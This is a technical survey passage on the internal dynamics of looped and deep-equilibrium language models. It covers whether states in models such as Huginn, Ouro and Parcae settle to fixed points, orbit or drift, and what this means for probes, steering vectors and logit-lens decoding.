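Blayney and colleagues tested whether four models reach a fixed point by running each for 128 passes on 256 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. At each layer, they measured how far the state was from its value on pass 128. This distance reaches zero on the last pass in any model, so only an early fall is evidence of a fixed point. The distance fell quickly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and a 770-million-parameter Parcae, but in Ouro 1.4B the state drifted throughout the run.

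Ouro's steps from one pass to the next became small, but small steps can still add up. If the steps have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total length is 2.3 after five steps and 5.4 after 127, and it grows without limit. Ouro also normalises its state at the end of every pass, so most of the drift there must be in the state's direction, not its length. Its features may not be turning, though, because a shift in the average state m(t) could account for all of that drift.

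Olszowiec and colleagues used a different criterion and far fewer passes. They measured the distance between the states after successive passes, then divided the average over the last third of these steps by the average over the first third. A token counts as settled if this ratio is below 0.25. The table shows the results on mathematics problems, simple arithmetic, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The third column is derived from the criterion. If the length of each step is a fixed fraction of the one before, the token counts as settled only when that fraction is below the value shown.

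| Model | Passes run | Step-to-step ratio needed to settle | Tokens that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 0.71 | 10–19% |
| Ouro 1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 0.71 | 40–62% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 0.71 | 93–96% |
| Ouro 2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 0.71 | 86–92% |
| LoopUS 1.7B | 20 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Huginn 3.5B | 16 | 0.87 | 98–99% |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 16 | 0.87 | 100% |

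The Thinking models are Ouro models with additional training on reasoning. LoopUS is a carry loop made from an ordinary Qwen3 model, with a gate that smooths changes to its state.

The criterion is stricter for short runs. In Ouro 1.4B the last step is still about half as long as the first. If its steps kept shrinking at the same rate over Huginn's 16 passes, the ratio of last step to first would be about 0.18 and its tokens would count as settled. They still might not be near a fixed point. The example with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also passes the six-pass test, with a ratio of 0.2, but never converges. The settling shares therefore measure how much the movement slows during a normal run, while the distances to pass 128 are better evidence of where the state ends up.

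Both Ouro sizes ran for six passes, so the length of the run cannot explain the gap between them. Depth is one possible reason. Ouro's developers made the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers partway through training, so each pass of the larger model goes through as many layers as two passes of the smaller one. If the ratio therefore halves twice, it reaches about 0.25. The ratio in Ouro 2.6B is at most 0.15, so depth is probably not the whole explanation.

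Problem difficulty had little effect on whether tokens settled. In every model, the share of settled tokens changed by less than 3 percentage points between the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH benchmark.

### Orbits and sliders

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) first reported lasting periodic motion in a looped language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, the paper that introduced Huginn. They plotted the states of individual tokens along the six directions in which the states varied most. Many tokens settled, but the token "3", in a mathematics problem about a 3-egg omelette, orbited in all six directions. Words such as "makes" and "thinks" often orbited too. In another prompt, the token "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern that Geiping and colleagues called a slider.

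They suggested that orbits might help with calculation, like the periodic patterns that researchers have found in small transformers trained on arithmetic. A slider might let Huginn count its passes, information that a Universal Transformer receives explicitly. The plots alone cannot confirm these guesses, but the patterns reappear when the loop starts from different random states, so they don't depend on the particular starting noise.

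Blayney and colleagues then measured how common such behaviour is. For each token in the GSM8K test set, they ran 128 passes and computed the cosine between the state after each pass and the final state. Their classifier works in this order:

1. If at least 90 per cent of the cosines are 0.95 or higher, the token has reached a fixed point.
2. Otherwise, the classifier removes any straight-line trend and uses a Fourier transform to split the series into oscillations of different frequencies. If the strongest one spans at least 0.05 from peak to trough and completes at least two cycles, the token is in an orbit.
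3. If there is no such oscillation but the trend rises by more than 0.05 over the run, the token is a slider. The remaining tokens are "unknown".

Without a system prompt, 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues had made their orbit plots with a long system prompt describing Huginn as a careful and curious assistant. With that prompt, 0.14 per cent of tokens failed to reach a fixed point, and almost all of these orbited. Replacing every token of the description with padding gave 0.05 per cent, so the effect depends on more than the prompt's length. A short prompt about mathematical reasoning gave 0.01 per cent.

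Orbits look more common when counted by problem instead of by token. With the long prompt, 2.8 per cent of the problems (about 37 of 1,319) contained at least one token that didn't settle, compared with 0.76 per cent (about 10) without a system prompt. In retrofitted Llama, only one problem contained such a token.

Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact rates vary considerably with the thresholds, which they chose by looking at the trajectories. Under all the settings they tried, orbits and sliders were rare, but the long prompt made them more common.

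The thresholds also miss small oscillations. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of 18 degrees, so a state can circle within that range and still count as fixed. A faint feature could even reverse its sign on every pass while barely changing the cosine between whole states. The rate of 0.02 per cent therefore applies to large movements of the whole state, and periodic changes in faint features could be more common.

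Orbits also appear at the layers inside the block, but for the same token the classifier frequently found an orbit at one layer and a fixed point at another. If the states of all tokens repeated exactly at one layer, they would have to repeat at every layer. The mixed cases may instead occur because the oscillation is below the classifier's threshold at some layers, or because attention brings it in from another token. In the problem with the largest orbit, most measures of how attention was spread across tokens stayed broadly the same from pass to pass, so even a strongly circling state need not change what the layers do. An orbit also doesn't imply that features rotate, because the circling may be limited to the average state.

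*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) suggests that some oscillations may be slowly decaying disturbances that do no useful work. It also cites work by Kim in which looped transformers with the same architecture, training objective and task performance developed different kinds of motion, including bounded motion that never settled. Some of Blayney and colleagues' untrained, randomly initialised 16-layer blocks also oscillated. An orbit is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to compute with it.

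### Sign flips in Huginn

The loop Jacobian shows small oscillations in more detail. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, estimated its largest eigenvalues in Huginn by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Jacobian, which avoids building the full matrix. They used Huginn's own answers to GSM8K problems. They replaced the model's random starting state with one computed from the tokens, so the results apply to this variant of Huginn.

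For three ordinary texts, the largest eigenvalue was real and negative in 10 of 15 measurements on the middle passes, with values from −1.10 to −0.82. A fourth text, chosen because small errors had an unusually large effect on its output, had positive values of 1.04 to 1.23 on passes 10 to 22 and a value of −0.95 on passes 30 to 32. Across all four texts, 8 of the 12 measurements on late passes were negative, and 10 had a magnitude below 1.

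An eigenvalue of −0.95 reverses a small disturbance on every pass and shrinks it by 5 per cent. About half of the disturbance is left after 14 passes and 0.1 per cent after 128. Gradual turning would need complex eigenvalues. Huginn may have some among its smaller eigenvalues, but the motion they produce dies out faster.

For most concepts, such a mode would produce a wobble and not a full reversal. As the state settles, a concept's direction approaches some final value u*, and only the remaining deviation changes sign:

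u(t) = u* + (−0.95)ᵗδ

Suppose δ is at right angles to u* and 30 per cent as long. The directions on the first two passes are then about 33 degrees apart. After 16 more passes, the directions on consecutive passes are about 15 degrees apart, and a probe fitted on one pass still works reasonably well on the next. The whole feature reverses only if u* is zero, and in that case the loop also gradually erases it.

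Lu and colleagues also found signs of alternation in the effect on the output. They took an error in the keys and values that attention stores on one pass and applied it to the stored values of a neighbouring pass. For passes 9 to 24, the two effects on the output had an average similarity of −0.38 on a cosine-like scale, compared with +0.31 for passes two apart. The same error therefore tended to have opposite effects on odd and even passes. This is a change in the causal direction, which can occur without a change in any concept's reading direction. Among the last eight passes, the similarity between neighbours was +0.13, so the alternation had faded.

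Some eigenvalues had magnitudes above 1, so disturbances along those directions grow for a while. In a separate survey of passes 13, 16 and 19 in 64 texts, 9 had an expanding positive mode, with eigenvalues up to 1.25. In the text with the unusually large errors, a disturbance introduced on pass 8 grew about sevenfold before it began to shrink. The model still settled, with the relative change in its attention keys falling steadily from 0.54 between the first passes to 0.044 between passes 16 and 17, and to 0.014 at the end.

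The state can settle even when the loop amplifies changes in some directions, because the model's own trajectory may hardly move along them. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) therefore separately measures how much the next pass stretches or shrinks the step the model has just taken, and the most the Jacobian can stretch a step in any direction. A steering vector can push the state in a direction the model rarely uses, so the second measurement may be relevant to steering even when the unedited state settles.

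### Small steps in new directions

The angles between successive steps are another possible sign of circling. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 with three separate loops: one around layer 4, one around layers 5 and 6, and one around layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank rapidly over the first 5 to 10 passes. As training went on, successive steps also became "increasingly orthogonal", or closer to perpendicular. In later checkpoints the cosine between them settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. Pappone and colleagues describe the path as a spiral.

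The angles between steps reveal little about the directions of features. Suppose the model writes a new concept along a different axis on each of three passes. The steps are all at right angles, but each concept stays where the model wrote it, so one probe per concept works from then on. A feature rotates only if the model moves a concept it has already written, whereas these steps come from adding new ones.

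A constant angle between successive steps doesn't establish that the path is a spiral. The cosine between successive steps is 0.6 if the path turns by 53 degrees on every pass, but also if each step has a component of 2 in a fixed direction and a perpendicular component of 1 that changes sign each time. Comparing steps two passes apart would separate these cases, because the cosine would be −0.28 for the spiral and 1 for the alternation. The measurements are also averages over many tokens in one small model, and the plots show only two dimensions.

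Pappone and colleagues apply the result in a way that doesn't depend on this distinction. They stop the loop when the difference between successive steps stays small for two passes in a row. A rule based only on the length of the steps can stop too late if the steps keep a constant length while changing direction, or too early if its threshold is loose. In their tests, loosening the new rule's threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no loss in prediction quality.

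### Why re-read loops settle

To isolate the cause of settling, Blayney and colleagues tested the normalisation schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models in their randomly initialised 12-layer models. They ran each scheme with and without input injection and averaged the results over five random initialisations. Most schemes reached a fixed point with injection, but none was stable without it.

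Ouro's normalisation scheme remained unstable even with injection. It normalises both the input and the output of each attention or MLP step before adding the output to the state. Huginn instead normalises the sum after each addition, and the retrofitted models normalise only the input. Blayney and colleagues call the instability of Ouro's scheme curious and don't explain it, but it suggests that adding injection to Ouro would not be enough to make it settle.

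The linear part of the update, h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Be, explains much of the benefit of injection. If two runs with the same prompt start from different states, each pass multiplies the difference between them by A. The difference shrinks to zero if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. Both runs then converge to (I − A)⁻¹Be, which still depends on the prompt. Without injection, A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1, so the linear part doesn't shrink any of the old state.

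A standard random initialisation of the injection matrix gives a radius of about 0.82 in a wide network. In the trained retrofitted models, Blayney and colleagues measured 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. With a radius of 0.5, the linear part alone eventually halves the difference between two states on each pass, so ten such passes leave about a thousandth of it.

The corresponding figure for Huginn is 0.24, but it cannot be interpreted in the same way because Huginn normalises its running state, so the linear equation doesn't describe its update. Lu and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of the complete pass, including attention, MLPs and normalisation, and the largest are close to 1 in size. If 0.24 determined how fast Huginn settled, the state would barely move after three or four passes, but its attention keys were still changing by 4.4 per cent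 at pass 16.

Another experiment shows that injection works partly by reducing how much of the old state carries over. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a number ρ sets how much of the old state enters the next pass. The size of the state remained stable at ρ = 0.25 but kept growing at ρ = 1, even though the model still received the prompt on every pass.

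A carry loop cannot let its whole state fade, because it stores the prompt nowhere else. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyzes loops without injection. If the spectral radius at the fixed point is below 1, the loop reaches that point easily, but the point doesn't depend on the input. If the radius is above 1, the loop practically never reaches the point. As the radius approaches 1, convergence becomes very slow. A carry loop that remembers its prompt therefore has to keep its state almost unchanged along some directions, where small additions can accumulate into drift.

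Even with injection, a spectral radius below 1 guarantees only that small disturbances near the fixed point fade eventually. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) studies loops that keep a fixed share of the old state and add the output of a block. These loops have Jacobians with a spectral radius below 1, but they can still enlarge some disturbances for a pass or more. The gap between the spectral radius and 1 narrows as the loop keeps more of the old state, and a single coordinate that fades slowly can nearly eliminate it. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) penalises a large spectral radius during training to improve stability.

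A model can also settle without using its loop. Geiping and colleagues abandoned two training runs before the one that produced Huginn. In the first, which added the prompt encoding to the state, the states of all tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were no better after 32 passes than after one. A probe fitted to the second model on its first pass would transfer perfectly to every later pass, because they would only repeat the first.

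## Deep equilibrium networks and models trained to converge

Most states in Huginn settle, but only as a by-product of its design and training. A deep equilibrium network instead defines its output as the settled state and finds it with a numerical solver. A probe then reads only one state per token. It no longer has to transfer between passes, provided that the network has one equilibrium for each prompt and the solver reaches it.

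The research on these two conditions concerns whole states, not feature directions. No published work appears to fit probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders to an equilibrium network. The closest is *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective* (2024), which analyses the geometry of the features such a network produces for each class in a classification task. It doesn't test whether a direction found in one state works in another.

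### One forward and one backward step

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from the observation that weight-shared networks tend to approach a fixed point as their depth grows. They replaced the stack of layers with an equation,

z* = F(z*, x)

where x is the input and F is the shared block. Solving it means finding a zero of g(z) = F(z, x) − z. Newton's method does this by repeating

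z(i+1) = z(i) − (J − I)⁻¹ g(z(i))

where J is the loop Jacobian at z(i), so J − I is the Jacobian of g. Inverting such a large matrix at every step would cost too much. Bai and colleagues therefore used Broyden's method, which builds up an approximate inverse from the steps it has already taken. The solver starts at zero and stops when g is small enough or it reaches a step limit.

Training requires the effect of the weights θ on z*. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives dz*/dθ = J·dz*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ, and therefore

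dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

This method, called implicit differentiation, uses a formula that doesn't include the solver's steps, so the computer doesn't need to store them. At about 110 million parameters, the equilibrium transformer used 3.7 GB of memory, compared with 9.0 GB for an ordinary 18-layer transformer, and had slightly lower perplexity on WikiText-103 (23.2 against 23.6). It took 2.8 times as long to train.

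For example, let F(z, x) = θz + x, with θ = 0.5 and x = 0.5, and let g(z) = F(z, x) − z. At z = 0, g is 0.5 and its slope is −0.5, so one Newton step gives 0 − 0.5/(−0.5) = 1, which is the equilibrium z*. For the backward step, ∂F/∂θ = z* = 1 and (1 − θ)⁻¹ = 2. Their product is dz*/dθ = 2. If the target is 1.2 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −0.2 × 2 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ rises to 0.54 and the equilibrium moves to about 1.09.

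The same inverse describes the effect of a steering vector. If the network has only one equilibrium, adding a vector v once to the solver's state has no lasting effect, because the solver returns to z*. Adding v inside every evaluation of F moves the equilibrium by about (I − J)⁻¹v. In the example, adding 0.1 each time moves it by 0.2.

### Solver steps are not passes

The three functions below all have their equilibrium at 1. The middle columns apply each function repeatedly, as an ordinary loop would, and the last column uses Newton's method.

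| Step | F(z) = 0.5z + 0.5 | F(z) = −0.5z + 1.5 | F(z) = −2z + 3 | Newton's method on any of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | −15 | 1 |

The loops approach 1 from below, alternate around it, or diverge. Newton's method takes the same single step in all three cases, so you can't tell from it how the loop itself would behave. One step is enough because the functions are straight lines, whereas curved ones need several. When the loop diverges, the solver still finds a state that the loop would never reach from this start.

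Bai and colleagues saw a similar difference in practice. After 12 epochs of training, a weight-shared transformer run layer by layer tended to oscillate around the fixed point, while Broyden's method converged steadily.

With a full step size, the first step of their solver is the same as an ordinary pass, but later steps also depend on the solver's history. The solver handles all tokens together, using inner products over the whole sequence, so an intermediate state at an early token can depend on later tokens. The causal attention in F prevents this in ordinary passes. A probe that works at one solver step and fails at the next therefore isn't evidence that the model has rotated a feature.

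The final state also depends somewhat on the solver's settings. Bai and colleagues used an error tolerance a thousand times looser at inference than in training, so a probe fitted on precisely solved states may later be applied to approximate ones. The number of steps also grew during training, so "step 10" is hard to compare between checkpoints.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of DEQs with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* (2023) regulates all the intermediate states to make the network more robust. These states may be more useful for probing, but they still depend on the solver. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) uses one linear classifier to make every prediction from the equilibrium, although harder inputs need more iterations to reach it. The features that determine the prediction must therefore be readable along the same directions regardless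 of the number of iterations.

### When the starting state matters

A network can have several equilibria for the same input, in which case the starting state determines which one it reaches. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a network path independent if it has the same long-run behaviour, either a fixed point or an orbit, from every starting state. If F brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed proportion, there is exactly one equilibrium. Common equilibrium networks don't have this restriction and can learn several equilibria.

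To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues solve for two inputs, A and B, from the usual starting state. They then solve for A again starting from B's equilibrium, and for B starting from A's. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's two equilibria. They trained networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 ones. One network scored 1.00 and solved every maze, and an optimiser could not find a starting state that led it to a different equilibrium. Another scored 0.32 and solved 87 per cent of the mazes from the usual starting state. From starting states the optimiser chose, its score fell to 0.09 and it solved none.

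Starting half of the training examples from random noise and varying the number of passes each made networks more path independent. Huginn's training includes both kinds of randomness, and *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* reports path independence in the full-size model.

A high score doesn't guarantee that every feature is the same, because a change in a faint feature may barely affect the cosine between whole states. Anil and colleagues also found a maze network with a score of 0.99 that entered different orbits under two solvers, yet solved more than 99.9 per cent of the mazes with either.

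A fixed probe can fail when a network has several equilibria, even if they all produce the same output. Suppose F(z) = tanh(2yz), where y is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it isn't. Repeatedly applying F brings z to 0 if the concept is absent, and to +0.96 or −0.96 if it is present, depending on the sign of the starting state. If the output depends only on z², both nonzero equilibria produce the same output. But a probe fitted on positive starts, with its threshold at 0.48, would miss the concept after every negative start. Refitting wouldn't help, because no single threshold separates 0 from both +0.96 and −0.96.

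*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) reports competing equilibria in looped networks that solve Sudoku. The experiment ran 256 hard puzzles from 512 random starting states. Some puzzles had one correct equilibrium that was easy to reach, but others had both correct and incorrect equilibria, or no correct one. States that had settled more fully usually gave better answers, but a settled state could still be wrong. A probe that detects whether the network has solved a puzzle would need training examples from both correct and incorrect equilibria.

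### When the equilibrium depends on the prompt

An equilibrium is useful only if it differs between prompts. Without input injection, a loop's fixed points don't depend on the prompt. Labovich proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that these points are isolated for almost all weights. If normalisation keeps the state bounded, there are finitely many. The prompt sets only the starting state, which determines which fixed point the loop reaches. At convergence, such a network can therefore represent a concept only by which fixed point it has reached, so the representation can't vary continuously. This limit doesn't apply to Ouro's normal runs, which stop while the state still carries information about the prompt.

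With injection, and if the spectral radius of J is below 1, the equilibrium changes smoothly with the input:

dz*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂x

This formula also shows why a feature's direction may differ between prompts. Suppose a concept always enters along the first of two coordinates, and J multiplies that coordinate by a and adds the result to the second. At equilibrium, the concept points along (1, a). If a is 0 for one prompt and 0.5 for another, the two directions are 27 degrees apart. Convergence removes differences between passes, but a probe must still work despite differences between prompts.

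Labovich tested single-layer looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums, which involves computing the running parity of a string of bits. For prefix sums, Labovich trained the models on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit ones. Without injection, every configuration scored zero on this task. Normalising the output of each step also helped, and the best normalised model beat the best unnormalised one by 13 points on Sudoku. The theory covers behaviour near an equilibrium and doesn't predict how many starting states lead there.

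In *Rethinking at Fixed Points*, the second part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang and colleagues studied Parcae-style models with 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They compared the vector injected for each token with the part of the token's settled state that carries over into the next pass. The average cosine was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest. Much of the carried state therefore lies along the direction of injection, as one would expect if the loop doesn't rotate the prompt's contribution. But components common to all tokens could inflate these figures, and the comparison uses one vector per token, so it doesn't show whether the directions for individual concepts stay the same.

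### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, start the solver from a good guess instead of zero. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer (the backbone) proposes an output vector y₀ for each token. A smaller weight-shared network then refines it by solving

y* = T(y*, y₀)

The matrix that embeds the input tokens also decodes y*, and it can decode y₀ and every solver step in between. In a 60-million-parameter test, this design averaged 8.4 solver steps, compared with 14.6 for a standard equilibrium network of the same size, and its perplexity was 34.1 rather than 42.2.

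After training, the solver was almost unnecessary, because decoding y₀ directly gave nearly the same quality as decoding y*. Decoded this way, the 140-million-parameter model did at least as well as a Parcae model of the same size after eight passes. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this effect equilibrium internalization. The training gradient passes through the equilibrium to the backbone and moves the backbone's proposals closer to the solver's answer.

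As in Ouro, decoding with a single matrix keeps the features that determine the next token in the same directions, but other features could still move. Internalization also limits what monitoring the solver could reveal, because most of the computation now happens in the backbone, whose layers have separate weights and can change basis more freely.

The refinement still needs y₀ at every step during training. When Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad supplied it only as the starting state, 12.4 per cent of tokens converged within the step limit, compared with 99.7 per cent in the full design. When they started from zero but still injected y₀, 71.3 per cent converged. They trained a separate model for each variant, so these results don't show that any one model has several equilibria.

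### Tokens that settle at different times

Even if every token reaches an equilibrium, they don't all reach it on the same pass. Huang and colleagues studied this in their own 100-million-parameter models, built on Huginn's design. They counted a token as settled once the change in its state fell below 2 per cent per pass and stayed there. The median token settled on pass 7 in a model trained with an average of 5 passes, and on pass 11 in one trained with an average of 25. A token's position in the text was only weakly related to when it settled (rank correlation 0.14), and some tokens settled before others that came earlier in the same text.

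At least half of the first model's tokens had therefore not settled by pass 5, the depth that Huang and colleagues normally use for evaluation. If a feature's direction changes while a token's state is still changing, a probe fitted at pass 5 has to average over several directions. If tokens with the concept tend to settle later than the others, the probe could also learn to detect how settled a token is. Grouping tokens by how much their state is still changing, as well as by pass number, would help separate these effects.

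How gradients flow during training also affects whether the states settle. Huang and colleagues trained small models with exactly five passes. When gradients flowed back through all five, perplexity rose from 20.6 at 5 passes to 26.1 at 64. When they flowed through only the last two, perplexity stayed almost constant (22.3 at 5 passes and 22.7 at 64). Cutting the gradient short gives the earlier passes no training signal of their own, so the block learns to predict well from whatever state it receives. This favours states that another pass leaves unchanged.

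Attention provides an indirect test of whether settled states can replace earlier ones. Normally, a token on its first pass attends to the keys and values that other tokens produced on their first pass. Huang and colleagues instead used the keys and values from the other tokens' final pass. This raised perplexity by at most 0.85 per cent at five passes in models trained with varying numbers of passes, but by about 21 per cent in a small model trained with exactly five passes and full gradients. The first result suggests that attention on early passes can use keys and values from late passes, which would be possible if the directions of the keys and values stayed the same. But this is weak evidence, because Huang and colleagues also prove that a loop which shrinks differences between states can recover from errors made on early passes.

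## How representations change from layer to layer within one pass

Decoding a looped model's state after every virtual layer will probably show a repeating pattern, even if every token has settled, because each pass takes the state through the same sequence of layers. This pattern repeats every 4 virtual layers in Huginn and every 24 in the smaller Ouro model. In an orbit, by contrast, the state at a single layer repeats only after several passes. The two are easy to confuse in a plot of all virtual layers in order.

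### Decoding Huginn in two ways

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for hidden step-by-step reasoning in Huginn. They ran its four shared layers 16 times, which gives 68 layers in total with the prelude and coda. The prompts asked for the result of sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, gave four solved examples and told the model to return only the final answer. After each layer, Lu and colleagues decoded the state s of the last prompt token in two ways:

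logit lens: U·N(s)

coda lens: U·N(C(N(s)))

Here N is the normalisation, U is the output matrix and C is the two coda layers. The coda lens, like the Jacobian lens, carries the state forward before decoding it.

Over 100 questions, the logit lens gave the token that Huginn finally predicted a good average rank at most layers but a far worse one at layer 4 on every pass (rank 1 is the most probable token). The coda lens gave that token a good average rank at layer 4 and poor ones elsewhere.

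The decoded tokens follow the same pattern. Lu and colleagues list the top five tokens for each of three examples, and the table shows how many of these 15 are digits or minus signs after pass 16.

| Layer in the block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 2 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 3 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| 4 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The proportions over all 100 questions are similar. In one example, the logit lens decoded the layer 4 state as "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same state as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. Twelve of the 15 tokens from the coda lens at layer 2 were variants of "answer".

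A state with two coordinates is enough to reproduce this. Suppose the output matrix reads a number from the first coordinate, and the coda swaps the two coordinates. Only the logit lens recovers the number from (1, 0), only the coda lens recovers it from (0, 1), and both recover it from (1, 1). If a lens doesn't recover the number, the state may still contain it in a coordinate that the lens doesn't read.

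The decoders suit different layers because of how they are trained. The coda receives only the state after layer 4, so nothing trains it to decode layers 1 to 3. The output matrix receives only states that have already passed through the coda, so nothing directly trains any of the four shared layers to suit the logit lens. Lu and colleagues suggest that layer 4 looks different because its output goes to layer 1 for the next pass and to the coda after the last one. They recommend checking whether a lens works at each layer separately.

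In a model without a coda, the end of the block should be the easiest place to decode, because the block's last layer also produces the final output. Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* by comparing the logit-lens prediction at each layer with the final prediction. One of their looped models runs 8 layers twice. The share of tokens whose prediction was close to the final one jumped sharply at the end of the first pass, to about 65 per cent. In a matching model with 16 separate layers, the share at layer 8 was about 30 per cent.

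### What an oscillating lens can and cannot show

The rank of a token can oscillate without any feature changing direction. Suppose the state contains the number 7, which gives the token "7" the highest logit, 2. Layer 4 then adds the same vector to every state, which gives 1,000 unrelated words a logit of 3 each. The token "7" falls from rank 1 to rank 1,001, although the direction that represents the number has not changed. A probe for the number would need at most a new threshold. Subtracting the average layer 4 state before decoding would restore the original rank.

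Such a shared shift probably doesn't explain all of Huginn's oscillation. It would put the same unrelated words at the top for every question, but after pass 16 the three lists for layer 4 have no word in common. Layer 4 may write the number in a different direction, or it may add other content that depends on the question. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could fit a probe for the predicted digit at layer 3 and apply it unchanged at layer 4.

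Even if the direction does change at layer 4, this isn't a rotation from one pass to the next. The logit lens finds digits again at layer 1 of the following pass, so layer 1 at least partly reverses any change made at layer 4. A probe fitted at layer 3 depends on the direction at layer 3 being the same on every pass, and the oscillation across layers isn't evidence for or against that.

To keep the oscillation out of their main analysis, Lu and colleagues followed only layer 3 with the logit lens and only layer 4 with the coda lens. They used 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 6 and 7 for 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should become prominent first and the 7 later, but both rose quickly during the first few passes. On most questions their order switched around pass 6, which could mean that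 the model revises its answer, but Lu and colleagues found no clear evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

The lens outputs depend on the number of passes as well as the layer. After pass 1, neither lens produced any digits at any layer in the three examples. At layer 3, the coda lens produced 6 digits out of 15 tokens after pass 8 and 13 after pass 16, while the logit lens produced 12 and 13. A researcher using only the coda lens might conclude that the number arrived late at layer 3, even though the logit lens could already decode it there after pass 8.

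### Stages that repeat on every pass

In ordinary transformers, early layers tend to gather information from many tokens, middle layers to hold the representations most useful for classifying the text, and late layers to prepare the next-token prediction. Researchers call these phases "stages of inference". Blayney and colleagues found that looped models often go through similar stages within each pass.

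For the first stage, they measured how widely attention is spread. If token i can attend to i tokens and gives them the weights a₁ to aᵢ, its score is

−(a₁ log a₁ + … + aᵢ log aᵢ) / log i

The mixing score measures how evenly a token spreads its attention over the tokens visible to it, averaged over all tokens except the first. If four tokens are visible, the score is 0 when all attention goes to one of them, 0.5 when it is split evenly between two, and 1 when it is split evenly among all four. In retrofitted Llama, each layer's mixing score soon became nearly constant from pass to pass, but the scores differed between layers, so they form a regular cycle when plotted over all virtual layers.

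Blayney and colleagues then compared the sequence of scores within a pass with the sequence in a model without a loop. For models with a prelude and coda, they included those layers in the comparison.

| Looped model | Model without a loop | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
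| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

Retrofitted Llama started as Llama 3.2, so it could have kept the original stages. Parcae and Ouro are stronger evidence, because they learned their stages while training as loops. Huginn's sequence has only eight layers, so a correlation of −0.24 is hard to distinguish from zero. Its frequent normalisation may explain why it has no recognisable stages. The normalisation prevents a few coordinates from growing extremely large, and in other models that growth drives changes in attention. When Blayney and colleagues removed these large values from retrofitted Llama, its stages no longer resembled those of the original Llama.

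The stages also appeared in small models that Blayney and colleagues trained with exactly four passes and a loss only on the final output, so the pattern does not require training each pass to make a good prediction. The stages can also occur twice within one block. In Ouro 2.6B, whose 48 layers began as two copies of the same 24, each half of the block resembles a complete run through Llama. Layers 10 and 34 may therefore do similar work, even though they have had separate weights since the duplication.

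### Ouro's early layers undo the output format

Blayney and colleagues studied the other two stages with ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. At every virtual layer, they trained a new probe to pick the right answer from the state averaged over all tokens. They also used the logit lens to score each option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Broadly, probe accuracy was highest in the middle layers, while logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end of the block.

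On later passes through Ouro, logit-lens accuracy started high, fell over the early layers and rose again towards the end. Ouro has no coda, so its last shared layers have to put the state into a form that the output matrix can decode. The next pass starts from this state, and its early layers convert it back into a form better suited to further processing. Ouro's shared block also contains neurons that strongly raise or lower the probabilities of particular tokens. In the other models, such neurons are mostly in the coda, which runs only once.

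Because of the U shape, a probe fitted at the end of pass 2 to read the predicted token may fail in the early layers of pass 3 and work again at the end of that pass. Someone who tests it only in the early layers could mistake the block's normal cycle for a rotation between passes. But as with Huginn, the fall in logit-lens accuracy doesn't prove that the prediction changes direction, because the early layers could add other content that masks the prediction when the output matrix is applied.

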